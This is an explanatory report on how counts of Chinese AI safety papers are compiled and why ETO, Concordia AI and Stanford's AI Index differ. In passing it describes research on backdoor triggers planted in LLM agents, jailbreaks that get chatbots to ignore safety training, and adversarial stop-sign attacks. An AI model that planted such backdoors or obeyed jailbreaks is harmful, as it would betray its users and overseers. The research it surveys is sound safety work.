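# Measuring China's contribution to AI safety research: how papers are counted and compared

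## What is counted, and who counts it

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. Much of it is published as scientific papers, and several organisations publish counts of them by country, institution or year. China's count draws particular interest because China is the main competitor of the United States in advanced AI, and outsiders want to know how much safety research is done there.

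Published counts of Chinese AI safety papers differ widely. On the *AI safety* page of its online Research Almanac, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, reports 6,772 Chinese articles on the subject from 2019 to 2024. *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, gives about 18 papers a month for 2024, or a little over 200 for the year. ETO's total averages 94 a month, but output grew by 365% over the period, so the 2024 figure is well above that average. If the growth was steady, there were roughly 2,100 articles in 2024, or nearly 180 a month, about ten times Concordia AI's rate.

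Both figures can be right, because ETO and Concordia AI define "AI safety" differently, search different sources and use different tests for whether a paper counts as Chinese.

### The broad and the frontier sense

In its broad sense, AI safety covers almost everything that can go wrong with a machine-learning system. It includes robustness (whether a system still works when its inputs are unusual or hostile), fairness, explainability, privacy, security and alignment (the effort to make a system's behaviour match what people intend). ETO uses this broad sense. *Still a drop in the bucket*, an ETO post on an earlier edition of the data, calls ETO's definition "very broad" and says ETO wanted "everything in the ballpark" because no single definition is authoritative.

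Two well-known papers show how broad a category AI safety research is. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's medical costs and treated cost as a stand-in for illness. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the software passed over many Black patients who needed the care. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt et al., 2018) showed that black and white stickers on a stop sign could make an image classifier read it as a speed-limit sign. The first paper is about fairness and the second about robustness, and both study systems that do a single job.

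The frontier sense is much narrower. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) limits it to risks from highly capable general-purpose models and from specialised models with dangerous abilities, such as those for bioengineering. The report gives GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, two large language models, as examples within this scope. It excludes the older GPT-3 as not capable enough, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a specialised system of low risk. Concordia AI took this scope from the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit.

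The papers that Concordia AI describes include one in which researchers at Peking University and WeChat AI attacked agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. They used backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model to make it misbehave when they appear. The attack worked well against agents that shop online and agents that call other software. In another paper, researchers at Microsoft Research Asia and the University of Science and Technology of China studied how to control the misuse of scientific AI, especially in chemistry, and built a benchmark of adversarial tests for it.

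The stop-sign paper and the backdoor paper both concern robustness, but they study attacks on different models, so a paper's topic alone cannot determine whether it belongs in a frontier count. Concordia AI includes only work on frontier models, mainly large models and models for scientific research. This gives it a clearly bounded set of papers but, as it acknowledges, excludes many safety-relevant ones on smaller models.

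Concordia AI also excludes papers on lethal autonomous weapons and most papers on AI security, meaning the protection of AI systems from theft and tampering, although the Chinese term 人工智能安全 (*réngōng zhìnéng ānquán*) covers both safety and security. It includes papers where the two overlap, such as those on the use of AI to mount cyberattacks or on hostile inputs to a frontier model.

### Counting papers

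In bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, the *corpus* is the body of papers that compilers search. It might be a single server, a set of conferences or a merged database such as ETO's Merged Academic Corpus, which holds hundreds of millions of articles. A *preprint* is a paper that its authors make public before or without peer review, usually on a server such as arXiv. Preprints matter in AI because researchers often post their results months before a conference or journal publishes them. A compiler who searches both kinds of source has to avoid counting the same work twice.

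An author's *affiliation* is the organisation named for that author on the paper. Compilers of tallies count authors by the country of that organisation because they have no practical way to find out the nationalities of thousands of people. China's total therefore includes a Canadian at Tsinghua University in Beijing but not a Chinese citizen at Stanford, who is counted for the United States. A *citation* is a mention of one paper in the reference list of another. Compilers use citations as a rough measure of influence and adjust for age, since older papers have had longer to collect them. ETO does this by selecting the most cited tenth of each year's papers.

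Anyone who counts papers must decide where to look, what counts as safety, what counts as Chinese, and how to credit a paper with authors in several countries. Suppose three researchers at Tsinghua and two at Stanford test whether a small face-recognition model works equally well for old and young people, and post their results in English as a preprint.

Anyone who searches only journals will miss this paper until a journal accepts it, which may never happen. ETO searches for articles with English titles and abstracts, so it would have had no record of the five if they had published only in Chinese.

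The paper is about fairness, so it counts as safety research in the broad sense. It fails the frontier test because its model is small and performs a single task. The choice between these definitions probably explains most of the gap between the two tallies, since most machine-learning research on fairness, privacy and robustness over those six years did not concern large general-purpose models.

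ETO counts a paper as Chinese if at least one author is at an organisation in China, while Concordia AI requires a "substantial contribution from Chinese authors". A paper with one such author out of five would meet ETO's criterion but might not meet Concordia AI's, while three out of five would presumably meet both. Counting by affiliation can also produce results that a newcomer may not expect. The chemistry paper above, for example, is partly the work of Microsoft Research Asia, the Beijing laboratory of an American company.

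Full counting credits one whole paper to every country with at least one author, so a paper shared by China and the United States adds one to each country's total. Fractional counting divides the paper in proportion to each country's authors, so if 60% are in China and 40% in the United States, China gets 0.6 and the United States 0.4. ETO's country figures use full counting, so adding them together would count joint papers more than once. Concordia AI's database lists only Chinese work, so it doesn't need to divide papers, but it also has no American figure compiled by the same method.

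### The organisations that count

ETO's Research Almanac covers AI safety as one of more than twenty topics, which range from autonomous systems to AI in medicine. It compiles them all in the same way, so a reader can compare a country's safety output with its output in other fields. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* says the data now cover 2019 to 2024 instead of 2018 to 2023, so older articles about ETO's results quote different numbers. A trained classifier identifies the safety papers, and ETO calls the results estimates.

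*AI Policy in China*, by Concordia AI staff member Kwan Yee Ng, describes the organization as a "Beijing based social enterprise focused on AI safety and governance". Concordia AI has published reports on the state of AI safety in China since October 2023, most recently in July 2026, and keeps a public database of the papers it counts. It also participates in the field it measures. It tests models for frontier risks, holds a safety forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and has briefed Google DeepMind and several Washington think tanks on its findings. It therefore knows the Chinese laboratories well and has an interest in the rest of the world noticing their work.

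Stanford University's AI Index is a yearly statistical report on all of AI. The safety-related chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has a section on the amount of academic work and where it comes from, but the chapter's subject is "responsible AI", which is wider than even the broad sense of AI safety. Responsible AI also includes legal liability, environmental sustainability and the truthfulness of a model's answers, so a country's total for responsible AI cannot be used as a count of its safety papers.

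### Why people want the numbers

For several years Western observers could not tell whether Chinese scientists and officials shared the worry, held by some leading Western researchers, that very powerful AI might cause a catastrophe. Papers are among the few pieces of public evidence that anyone can count. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued that a growing number of papers, together with public statements and government documents, suggested that China did share the concern. He noted that the papers dealt with the alignment and robustness of frontier systems and often built on work from Western universities, and that most came from university groups and relatively few from China's leading AI companies, in contrast with the United States.

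The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a later account of a visit by the podcast host Nathan Labenz, makes the same kind of argument. It puts the entries in Concordia AI's database at 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026 and compares them with Labenz's own estimate of 50 to a few hundred for the United States and other English-speaking countries. It concludes that the two sides differ by multiples, not orders of magnitude. Anyone can inspect the database behind the Chinese figure, but the other figure is one observer's estimate, and its range is wide enough to allow near-parity or a large American lead.

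Some people cite low counts to argue the opposite, that China does not take the risks seriously. China produces more AI research than any other country, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*, yet authors at Chinese organisations appear on only 12% of ETO's safety articles, against 21% for the United States. On this reading, Chinese institutions have the researchers but assign them to other work. However, safety made up only about 2% of AI research worldwide in ETO's earlier data and was a small part of the total in both countries, so if a small share proved indifference, it would also prove that the United States is indifferent.

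Another low figure comes from safety tests rather than papers. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reported in October 2026 that the research firm SemiAnalysis had looked at 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety results for 31. This figure reflects what the companies do more directly than any count of university papers can. But SemiAnalysis gave no comparable American figure, and companies may run tests that they never publish.

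Sheehan argues from a trend, while the opposing case rests on the level of ETO's shares. The figures on both sides may be correct, since a small number can grow fast. It is also uncertain which risks people are concerned about. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, has written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) urges caution about that belief, and treats the safety pledge that major Chinese AI companies signed in December 2024 as an example of imagined agreement. Counts of safety papers call for the same caution, because a total does not show which dangers the researchers had in mind.

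The size of a literature depends on funding as well as on how worried people are. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* argues that the main obstacle in China is money, and rejects both the claim that China is inherently less concerned and the claim that it has now been won over. Independent safety organisations in China have almost no funding, and graduates who care about the risks have few ways to work on them for a living outside poorly funded doctoral programmes and a handful of posts. A low count may therefore reflect a shortage of jobs more than a lack of concern. Growth in the count may not show rising concern either, since a computer scientist may write about attacks on language models because conferences accept such papers, without holding any view about catastrophe.

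## Where the papers are found: preprint servers, conferences, journals and Chinese-language databases

Chinese researchers can post AI safety papers on preprint servers, submit them to conferences or English-language journals, or publish them in Chinese, and many do more than one of these. Researchers in China and the United States have different publishing habits, so the choice of sources affects China's share of the total as well as the number of Chinese papers.

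### Preprint servers

Most machine-learning researchers post their preprints on arXiv, a free American server that opened in 1991. Its moderators check that a submission looks like research and is in the right category, but they do not review it in depth, so a paper can appear within days. Chinese machine-learning groups use arXiv as routinely as American ones. An arXiv search probably finds most of what Chinese computer scientists write in English about large language models, including papers that conferences later reject.

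The same search finds fewer of the papers in other parts of the broad field. Engineers who test cars' vision systems or try to explain the output of medical-imaging software often publish directly in journals, and scholars of law and public policy seldom post on arXiv. The missing engineering papers probably lower China's measured share. ETO found that, in AI research as a whole, Chinese researchers seem to concentrate more than Americans on robotics and especially on computer vision, and much of the applied work in those fields appears in journals.

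arXiv's own records usually give the authors' names without their affiliations. A compiler who wants to know a paper's country has to extract it from the text of the paper or find the same paper in another database. If both attempts fail, the paper belongs to no country. Some of the safety articles in ETO's data lack this information, and ETO warns that the gap could affect its Chinese figures.

China has its own preprint server, ChinaXiv, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences opened in 2016. It accepts papers in Chinese and English but is far smaller than arXiv, and researchers who want foreign readers have little reason to prefer it. A compiler who ignores ChinaXiv probably misses few AI safety papers, though nearly all of the missed papers would be Chinese.

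### Conferences and China's ranking of them

In machine learning, conferences carry more prestige than most journals. Reviewers at the leading conferences usually reject well over half of submissions, and the organisers publish the rest in proceedings. The best known are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The AAAI conference covers the whole of AI, and the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs the main conference on language processing.

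Proceedings are convenient to count, because each paper has passed review, has a fixed date and normally lists its authors' affiliations. But they hold only a fraction of the research. Much of the work on how people trick chatbots into ignoring their safety training, or on how chatbots produce abusive or false text, appears at ACL and its sister conferences, where Chinese universities and companies publish heavily. A count that covers NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR but leaves out ACL therefore probably understates China's output on the kind of model that the frontier sense of safety is about.

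Researchers at leading computer security conferences, such as the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy and the USENIX Security Symposium, present attacks that plant backdoors in a model or recover private data from it. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) acknowledges that its count of privacy papers is probably too low because some appear at such conferences. The same must be true of its count of security papers. Chinese, American and European groups all publish at these conferences, so it isn't clear whose share would rise if the count included them.

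Chinese computer scientists have a particular career incentive to publish in the most prominent venues. The China Computer Federation (CCF), the country's main professional society for computing, publishes a list that sorts conferences and journals in each branch of computing into classes A, B and C. NeurIPS, ICML, AAAI and ACL are in class A for AI, and the leading security conferences are in class A for security. Many Chinese departments use the list when deciding whether doctoral students can graduate and whom to hire and promote. A student who needs a class A paper will try NeurIPS before a small specialist meeting, even if the specialist meeting has a better audience for the work.

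This concentrates Chinese papers in the conferences that foreign compilers are most likely to search. It also discourages Chinese researchers from writing for workshops, the small meetings attached to large conferences, where a good deal of early alignment research appears, because the list gives credit only for full papers. Papers at AI ethics conferences also earn them less credit than papers at NeurIPS or ICML. However, researchers do not always follow the list. Its 2022 edition left out ICLR, but Chinese groups still submitted papers there in large numbers.

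### English-language journals

Journals publish more slowly than conferences, but they carry much of the research that applies AI to engineering, medicine and security. Chinese universities also reward journal articles, using separate journal rankings. A count based only on conference papers leaves these articles out.

China's share of a broader database gives some idea of what a search of a few conferences can miss. Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, used data from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of journal articles, conference papers and workshop papers. China's share of all AI publications rose from under 5% in 2000 to nearly 36% in 2025, while the combined share of the United States and the European Union fell from over 57% to less than 25%. Hung used fractional counting, so international collaboration does not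 inflate China's share. However, these figures cover all AI research, and a country can be strong in AI overall but much weaker in safety.

Hung argues that the American share has fallen partly because researchers have left universities for technology companies, whose work is less likely to appear in OpenAlex. If so, a corpus built on OpenAlex undercounts research at companies such as Google and OpenAI. The undercount may be larger for safety than for other subjects, because American companies employ so many safety researchers.

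### Chinese-language publications and access to CNKI

The largest collection of Chinese scholarship is the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a commercial platform that dates from 1999. Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* cites an estimate that CNKI holds more than 90% of the scholarly work published in China. Its rival Wanfang Data sells access to a similar mix of journals, theses and conference papers, and the two collections overlap heavily.

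For AI safety, the Chinese-language databases hold mainly survey articles by computer scientists, master's and doctoral theses, and writing by scholars of law, ethics and public policy on 人工智能安全. Adding the theses to a corpus of conference papers would count some research twice, because a doctoral thesis in computer science often collects papers that its author has already published in English. The legal and policy writing is less likely to have an English version, and leaving it out misses Chinese work that has no counterpart in the English-language sources.

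According to the Council on East Asian Libraries' *The Joint Statement on CNKI Suspension* (2023), China's internet regulator imposed new oversight requirements in March 2023, and from 1 April CNKI suspended foreign users' full-text downloads of theses, conference proceedings, patents and statistics. The list that the German library service CrossAsia gave its readers had the national population census instead of patents.

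Foreign users kept some access to CNKI during the suspension. Ithaka S+R's *Reflecting on Restricted Access to a Chinese Research Lifeline* noted that China Academic Journals, CNKI's largest database, stayed fully accessible. The *Chinese regulatory actions impact map* (2023), from East View, CNKI's distributor in the United States, separated databases that were completely unavailable from those that had lost only full-text downloads. Users could still search the second group and read abstracts and citation data.

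Most of the suspended material came back a year later. California Digital Library's *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* says that the University of California began to regain access in mid-March 2024 and that the theses were fully back by April. Stanford Libraries' *Chinese electronic resources* lists conference proceedings, statistical yearbooks, the census and both kinds of thesis as restored. Researchers at subscribing universities abroad can therefore read most of what was available before April 2023.

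In South China Morning Post's *A portal to China is closing, at least temporarily*, Victor Shih, who studies Chinese elite politics at the University of California San Diego, said that CNKI had withheld "thousands of articles from foreign users" even before the suspension. The Council on East Asian Libraries also mentions earlier limits on parts of the journals database, which it attributes to copyright problems. The restored access may not include these articles, and foreign readers cannot easily tell what is missing.

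Counting Chinese-language papers by subject also requires titles and abstracts in bulk, in a form that a program can process, which a library subscription does not normally allow. Shih suspected that the 2023 restrictions might have come from official unease about such mass downloading. So although individual scholars can use CNKI again, the obstacle to counting papers is likely to remain.

ETO says that its totals for Chinese organisations in AI research as a whole would probably be higher if it counted articles in Chinese, but it does not estimate by how much. In AI safety, ETO attributes 6,772 articles to China, which is 12% of its total. The American share is 21%, which works out at nearly 12,000 articles, so China would need about 5,000 more to draw level, an increase of about 75%.

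CNKI is large enough that a search of its law, policy and technical journals using a broad definition of safety might well find that many. The American lead in broad AI safety research is therefore partly due to counting only papers with an English title and abstract. Counts of frontier safety research probably miss far fewer Chinese papers, because Chinese researchers who work on the newest models want international readers, and the CCF list gives them another reason to write in English.

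### Joining several sources into one

No single source is adequate, so compilers often merge several, matching records that describe the same paper and keeping only one. Stanford HAI does this for its count of all AI publications. It starts with OpenAlex, which by its account has more than 260 million records, and matches them to DBLP, a computer science index whose staff check its records closely. Stanford HAI uses DBLP to help decide whether a paper belongs to a conference or a journal when OpenAlex's labels conflict.

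Stanford HAI first matches records by DOI, a permanent code that a publisher or server assigns to a document. It then matches the remaining papers by title and year of publication.

Both steps can miss duplicates when a paper exists as a preprint and as a conference paper. Suppose the five researchers at Tsinghua and Stanford in the earlier example post their study of face recognition on arXiv in November 2023 and present it at a conference in July 2024 under a shorter title. The preprint has a DOI from arXiv, while the conference version has either a different one or none, since some machine-learning conferences don't assign them. The titles and years differ as well. A compiler who relied on these two steps would keep both records, and under full counting China and the United States would each get two papers for one piece of research.

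Looser rules catch more of these pairs. A program can ignore capital letters and punctuation in titles, compare abstracts, or accept a match if most of the authors are the same. But looser rules also merge different papers. Author names are a particularly weak guide for Chinese papers, because many researchers have the same name when it is written in Latin letters, and a busy laboratory may publish several similar papers in a year with nearly the same authors.

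A compiler who has correctly matched the versions of a paper must still choose a date for it. Stanford HAI uses the most recent version, which would put the face-recognition paper in 2024, while using the first appearance would put it in 2023. Chinese safety output in ETO's data grew by roughly 36% a year on average, so a compiler who dated every paper a year earlier than another did would report about a third more Chinese papers for the same year. Databases are also slow to add new work. Hung treats the 2025 figures from OpenAlex as provisional for this reason, and a fall in the last year of any tally may only reflect a delay in indexing.

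### The AI Index as a count of selected conferences

Stanford HAI avoids most of these problems in its count of responsible-AI papers by searching only six conferences. Four are NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI. The other two are the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), both of which specialise in the social effects of AI. Stanford HAI does not count preprints, so a paper with an earlier arXiv version appears only once.

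Stanford HAI collects the papers from the conferences' websites and keeps those that contain keywords such as "differential privacy", "group fairness", "interpretability" and "red teaming". The keywords do not include "alignment". People then check the papers that matched the most ambiguous words, such as "bias", and a language model checks the rest by title and abstract.

The total number of responsible AI papers rose from 1,278 in 2024 to 1,521 in 2025. They make up about 8% of the papers at each of the four general conferences, and Stanford HAI describes that share as flat since 2019. Much of the growth therefore comes from conferences accepting more papers on every subject. Security and safety was the largest of four overlapping topics in 2025, with 641 papers, ahead of fairness, explainability and privacy.

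The country figures changed abruptly. The table gives them from the last two editions. The later edition also revised the numbers for 2024.

| Country or region | 2024, in the 2025 edition | 2024, in the 2026 edition | 2025, in the 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 268 | 322 | 812 |
| United States | 669 | 788 | 394 |
| Singapore | 39 | not given | 112 |
| United Kingdom | 67 | not given | 103 |
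| Hong Kong | 46 | not given | 98 |
| Germany | 80 | not given | 68 |
| Canada | 55 | not given | 54 |
| All papers | 1,278 | 1,278 | 1,521 |

On these figures, the share of papers with Chinese authors rose from a quarter in 2024 to 53% in 2025, while the American share fell from 62% to 26%. Stanford HAI calls the reversal sharp but consistent with China's general lead in AI publications and citations. China had led in AI publications for years before 2025, so that lead can explain why China might come first, but not why its count rose two and a half times in a single year while the American count halved.

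Part of the change may come from how papers are assigned to countries. Between the two editions, Stanford HAI raised the American figure for 2024 by 18% and the Chinese figure by 20% without changing the total. Crediting joint papers more completely would have this effect, because a paper that had counted for one country would then count for two. This revision is too small to account for the reversal, and the 2026 edition gives figures for both years. Still, a halving of American papers at growing conferences is surprising enough to need confirmation from another count. China probably led in 2025, but the size of its lead is doubtful. The United States still has the largest total for 2019 to 2025.

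Stanford HAI does not divide each country's papers by topic. If China's 812 papers followed the overall pattern, about 340 would fall under security and safety. Stanford HAI also counts Hong Kong separately. Adding Hong Kong's papers to the mainland's would give a total between 812 and 910, depending on how many papers have authors in both places.

FAccT and AIES probably lower China's share, because researchers at American and European universities write most of their papers and the CCF list gives Chinese researchers little reason to submit there. Responsible AI accounts for 67% of the papers at FAccT and 55% at AIES, so these conferences add far more to the count than their size would suggest. If they supplied 250 of the 1,521 papers in 2025, none with a Chinese author, China's share without them would be 64% instead of 53%. The same assumption for 2024 raises China's share only from 25%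 to 31%, still well behind the United States, so the ethics conferences affect the size of the gap between the countries but did not cause the reversal.

Whether to include FAccT and AIES depends on the purpose of the count. A study of a biased hiring system belongs to responsible AI as much as an attack on a chatbot does, and a count without these conferences would omit much of the best American and European work on such systems. A count of frontier safety research would instead include ACL and the security conferences, which would add more Chinese papers.

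### Sanctions, visas and conference rules

A count that relies on a few conferences can also shift if the rules on who may attend or publish there change. In March 2026 a dispute over American sanctions nearly shut some Chinese institutions out of NeurIPS.

The conference published a new handbook on 23 March with a link to a search tool for sanctioned organisations. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) explains that the tool came from the US Treasury and that people were confused about who could publish, edit or review papers. The organisers said the law required them to refuse submissions from sanctioned institutions. The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026) names Huawei, the drone maker DJI, China Telecom and the chipmaker SMIC among the companies affected.

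Chinese organisations reacted within days. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that some senior researchers resigned from their roles at the conference and that CCF urged its members to disengage unless the rule changed. The Chinese Association of Automation made a similar appeal. The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, complained that the conference was excluding Chinese contributors on the basis of a unilateral American list, according to Tang's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (2026). *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026) reported that CAST also announced it would stop paying for Chinese scholars to attend and stop counting NeurIPS papers in its evaluations. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference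 after ban on papers* described CAST's announcement as a boycott.

The organisers apologised on 27 March. In a statement, NeurIPS (2026) said the tool covered many more restrictions than the conference had to follow, and blamed a misunderstanding between its foundation and its lawyers. It replaced the link and said its policy was the same as in earlier years and in line with those of other international conferences. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook now refers authors to guidelines from the US State Department.

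The dispute cannot explain the 2025 figures in the AI Index, which cover papers from before it began. Any effect would appear in the 2026 count. The rule lasted only a few days, so CAST's threat may have mattered more. Researchers who expect no credit for a NeurIPS paper have good reason to submit it elsewhere. Some Chinese participation continued, since NeurIPS lists people from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group on its organising committee.

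A boycott would affect some counts more than others. If a Huawei researcher withheld a safety paper from NeurIPS and posted it on arXiv, a count based on arXiv would still include it. The AI Index would not count it unless it appeared at another of the six conferences. China's AI Index total for 2026 could therefore fall just because Chinese researchers published the same work elsewhere.

Visa problems have a weaker effect on paper counts. An author who cannot travel misses the meeting, but the paper usually stays in the proceedings, often because a co-author presents it. NeurIPS is holding its 2026 meeting in Sydney, with smaller sites in Atlanta and Paris, so participants can attend without an American visa.

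Migration has more influence because papers are counted by affiliation, so a Chinese graduate who stays in Beijing instead of moving to California adds to China's count. In another chapter of the 2026 AI Index, Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. These figures are not specific to Chinese researchers and do not isolate the effect of visas.

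### Safety work outside the paper databases

Some safety research never becomes a paper. Researchers publish arguments and early results on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, two websites whose contributors are mostly in the United States and Britain. Anthropic uses its own website to publish much of its research on the inner workings of language models. A count that leaves out such posts misses mainly American and British research. The omission affects counts that define safety narrowly more than those that define it broadly, since few people use these sites to write about medical software or credit scoring.

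Most counts also omit system cards, the reports in which companies describe how they tested a new model. This again favours China, since American companies publish more of them. Even so, Stanford HAI found that developers rarely report results on shared safety benchmarks, although they also run internal tests whose results outsiders cannot easily compare.

It is harder to tell whose work is undercounted more when government evaluations are left out. The British and American institutes that test advanced models publish some of their findings as web reports, which paper counts usually miss, and Chinese state laboratories publish some of theirs only in Chinese. Technical standards are a clearer example of Chinese work that paper counts miss. TC260, the committee that writes China's national cybersecurity standards, has produced detailed requirements for chatbots' training data and answers. Researchers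 from universities and companies help draft such documents, but paper counts don't credit their institutions for this work.

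## Deciding which papers are about safety: keywords, classifiers and hand selection

Once compilers have chosen a corpus, they must pick out the safety papers in it. ETO points out that the field has no standard journal and no category of its own in the main research repositories. Compilers can instead search for keywords, train a classifier, follow citations, ask a language model or read the papers themselves, and most combine two or more of these methods. Every method includes some unrelated papers and misses some relevant ones. These errors distort a comparison between countries when they affect one country's papers more than another's.

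### Keyword search

A keyword search returns every paper that has a chosen word in its title or abstract. It takes little work, and anyone with the same database can repeat it. The obvious keywords are "safety", "alignment" and "robustness", but computer scientists also use all three to mean other things.

A search for "safety" returns *Deep Learning for Site Safety* (2020), by Nath, Behzadan and Paal, which describes software that checks pictures of building sites for workers without hard hats or safety vests. This is AI research about safety, but the danger comes from the building site and the AI is there to reduce it. In computer vision, "alignment" usually means matching up images or finding fixed points in them, so a search for that word returns papers such as Kazemi and Sullivan's *One Millisecond Face Alignment with an Ensemble of Regression Trees* (2014), which is about locating the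 eyes, nose and mouth in a photograph. A search for words beginning with "robust" returns *RoBERTa: A Robustly Optimized BERT Pretraining Approach* (2019), in which Liu and colleagues trained a language model to get higher scores on standard tests.

*Who Cares About Trust?*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown University centre that runs ETO, helps to explain why these words work so badly. It found "safety", "reliability" and "robustness" scattered across many areas of AI research, probably because people in every area want their systems to have these qualities. "Explainability" and "privacy" make better search words because they were concentrated in fewer areas, where researchers study them as subjects in their own right.

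The same searches miss important papers. In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2014), Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to see could make an image classifier get a picture completely wrong. Thousands of papers on such attacks followed, yet neither the title nor the abstract of the 2014 paper contains a word that begins with "safe", "robust" or "align". Nor does the title of Christiano and colleagues' *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which led to the method that AI companies later used to make chatbots behave as people want. Keyword searches can easily miss papers that open a new line of research because the usual vocabulary comes later. Aiken, Dunham and colleagues warned in *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (2024) that keyword lists take a long time to build and can become outdated. Someone making a list in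 2020 would have had no reason to include "jailbreak", the current term for a prompt that gets a chatbot to ignore its safety training.

A literature review gives some idea of how many unrelated papers a keyword search brings in. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers containing a term for AI, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a general word such as "model" or "data". They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following references to and from 11 influential papers. After reading everything in two rounds, they kept 383.

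If all 383 papers kept came from the search, about 14% of its results were relevant. If all 117 extra papers were among those kept, the figure falls to 10%. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh rejected papers tied to a single application, some of which would count as safety research in the broad sense, so a compiler like ETO would have found more of the results useful. It would probably still have to discard most of the papers from such a search.

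### The Chinese word for safety

Searching in Chinese adds another difficulty because 安全 (*ānquán*) means both "safety" and "security", so 人工智能安全 covers both AI safety and AI security. The word also appears in the ordinary terms for cybersecurity, food safety and workplace safety. A search for papers containing both 安全 and 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence") will therefore return papers about software for building sites and software that detects hackers.

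Even the full phrase 人工智能安全 covers more than most English speakers would expect. Much Chinese work under this name concerns content security (内容安全, *nèiróng ānquán*), which means keeping prohibited material, including fraud, pornography and political statements, out of what a system produces or publishes. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid output that incites people to overthrow the state. Testing whether a chatbot refuses to produce such output is 人工智能安全 work, though a foreign reader might call it censorship.

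A report from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, shows how broadly the Chinese term for AI safety can be used. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding translated part of it in his ChinAI newsletter as *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, using both English words because neither was enough alone. The report covers jailbreaks and "value alignment lapses", which most English definitions of AI safety would include. It also mentions that a Chinese news platform had blocked more than 930,000 pieces of low-quality AI-generated content, which has little to do with whether an AI system is safe.

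The content of work labeled "safety" can also change. Ding noted that CAICT's safety benchmark, a standard set of tests for models, covered topics such as "appeal for power" when it appeared in April 2024. The update for the first quarter of 2025 gave results only for hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods as fact.

Concordia AI defines safety as protection against broadly harmful consequences of AI, such as accidents and misuse. It excludes most security research, including work on securing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), data, and the buildings where companies develop AI. It includes research on the misuse of AI for biological and chemical weapons, as well as work on cyberattacks and hostile inputs, where safety and security overlap. Robustness to hostile inputs would normally count as security, since someone is attacking the system,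 but Concordia AI treats it as both.

Concordia AI also distinguishes frontier safety from content security. In 2024 it noted that several Chinese industry associations had set up projects or committees on 人工智能安全, but that these dealt mainly with content and data security.

This line is hard to apply to individual papers. A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent may also get it to insult a political leader, and researchers may test both in the same experiment. FLAMES, a benchmark from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, tests language models for ordinary kinds of harmlessness and for Chinese values such as harmony. Concordia AI lists it as an example of frontier safety research, but someone using stricter criteria could reasonably class part of it as content security.

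Chinese researchers who write in English have to choose between "safety" and "security", and their choices differ. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a survey from a group at Tianjin University, uses "safety" for the responsible development and use of language models and "security" for their defence against technical threats. But Concordia AI lists the AI Security Lab at Shanghai Jiao Tong University among the groups important for frontier safety research. A search for "safety" alone could miss papers from such a group, while a search for both words would return a lot of research on ordinary computer security.

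### Precision, recall and how to correct a count

Precision is the share of flagged papers that are about safety. Recall is the share of all safety papers that the method flags. Improving one usually worsens the other. For example, a longer list of keywords finds more safety papers but also brings in more unrelated ones.

Anyone who knows both figures can correct a count:

true number ≈ flagged number × precision ÷ recall

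Multiplying by precision removes the papers that don't belong. Dividing by recall then adds an allowance for the papers that the method missed.

Suppose a compiler flags 1,000 papers from Country A, with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.8. About 900 of them are real safety papers, and these are 80% of Country A's safety papers, so the country has about 1,125 in total. The compiler also flags 600 papers from Country B. The table shows how many real safety papers Country B has under two assumptions about the method's errors.

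| | Flagged papers | Precision | Recall | Real papers | Compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1,125 | 100% |
| Country B, with more unrelated papers flagged | 600 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 450 | 40% |
| Country B, with more real papers missed | 600 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1,080 | 96% |

In the uncorrected figures, Country B's output is 60% of Country A's. Its real output could be much lower than that or almost equal to Country A's, depending on whether the method wrongly includes Country B's papers that aren't about safety or misses ones that are.

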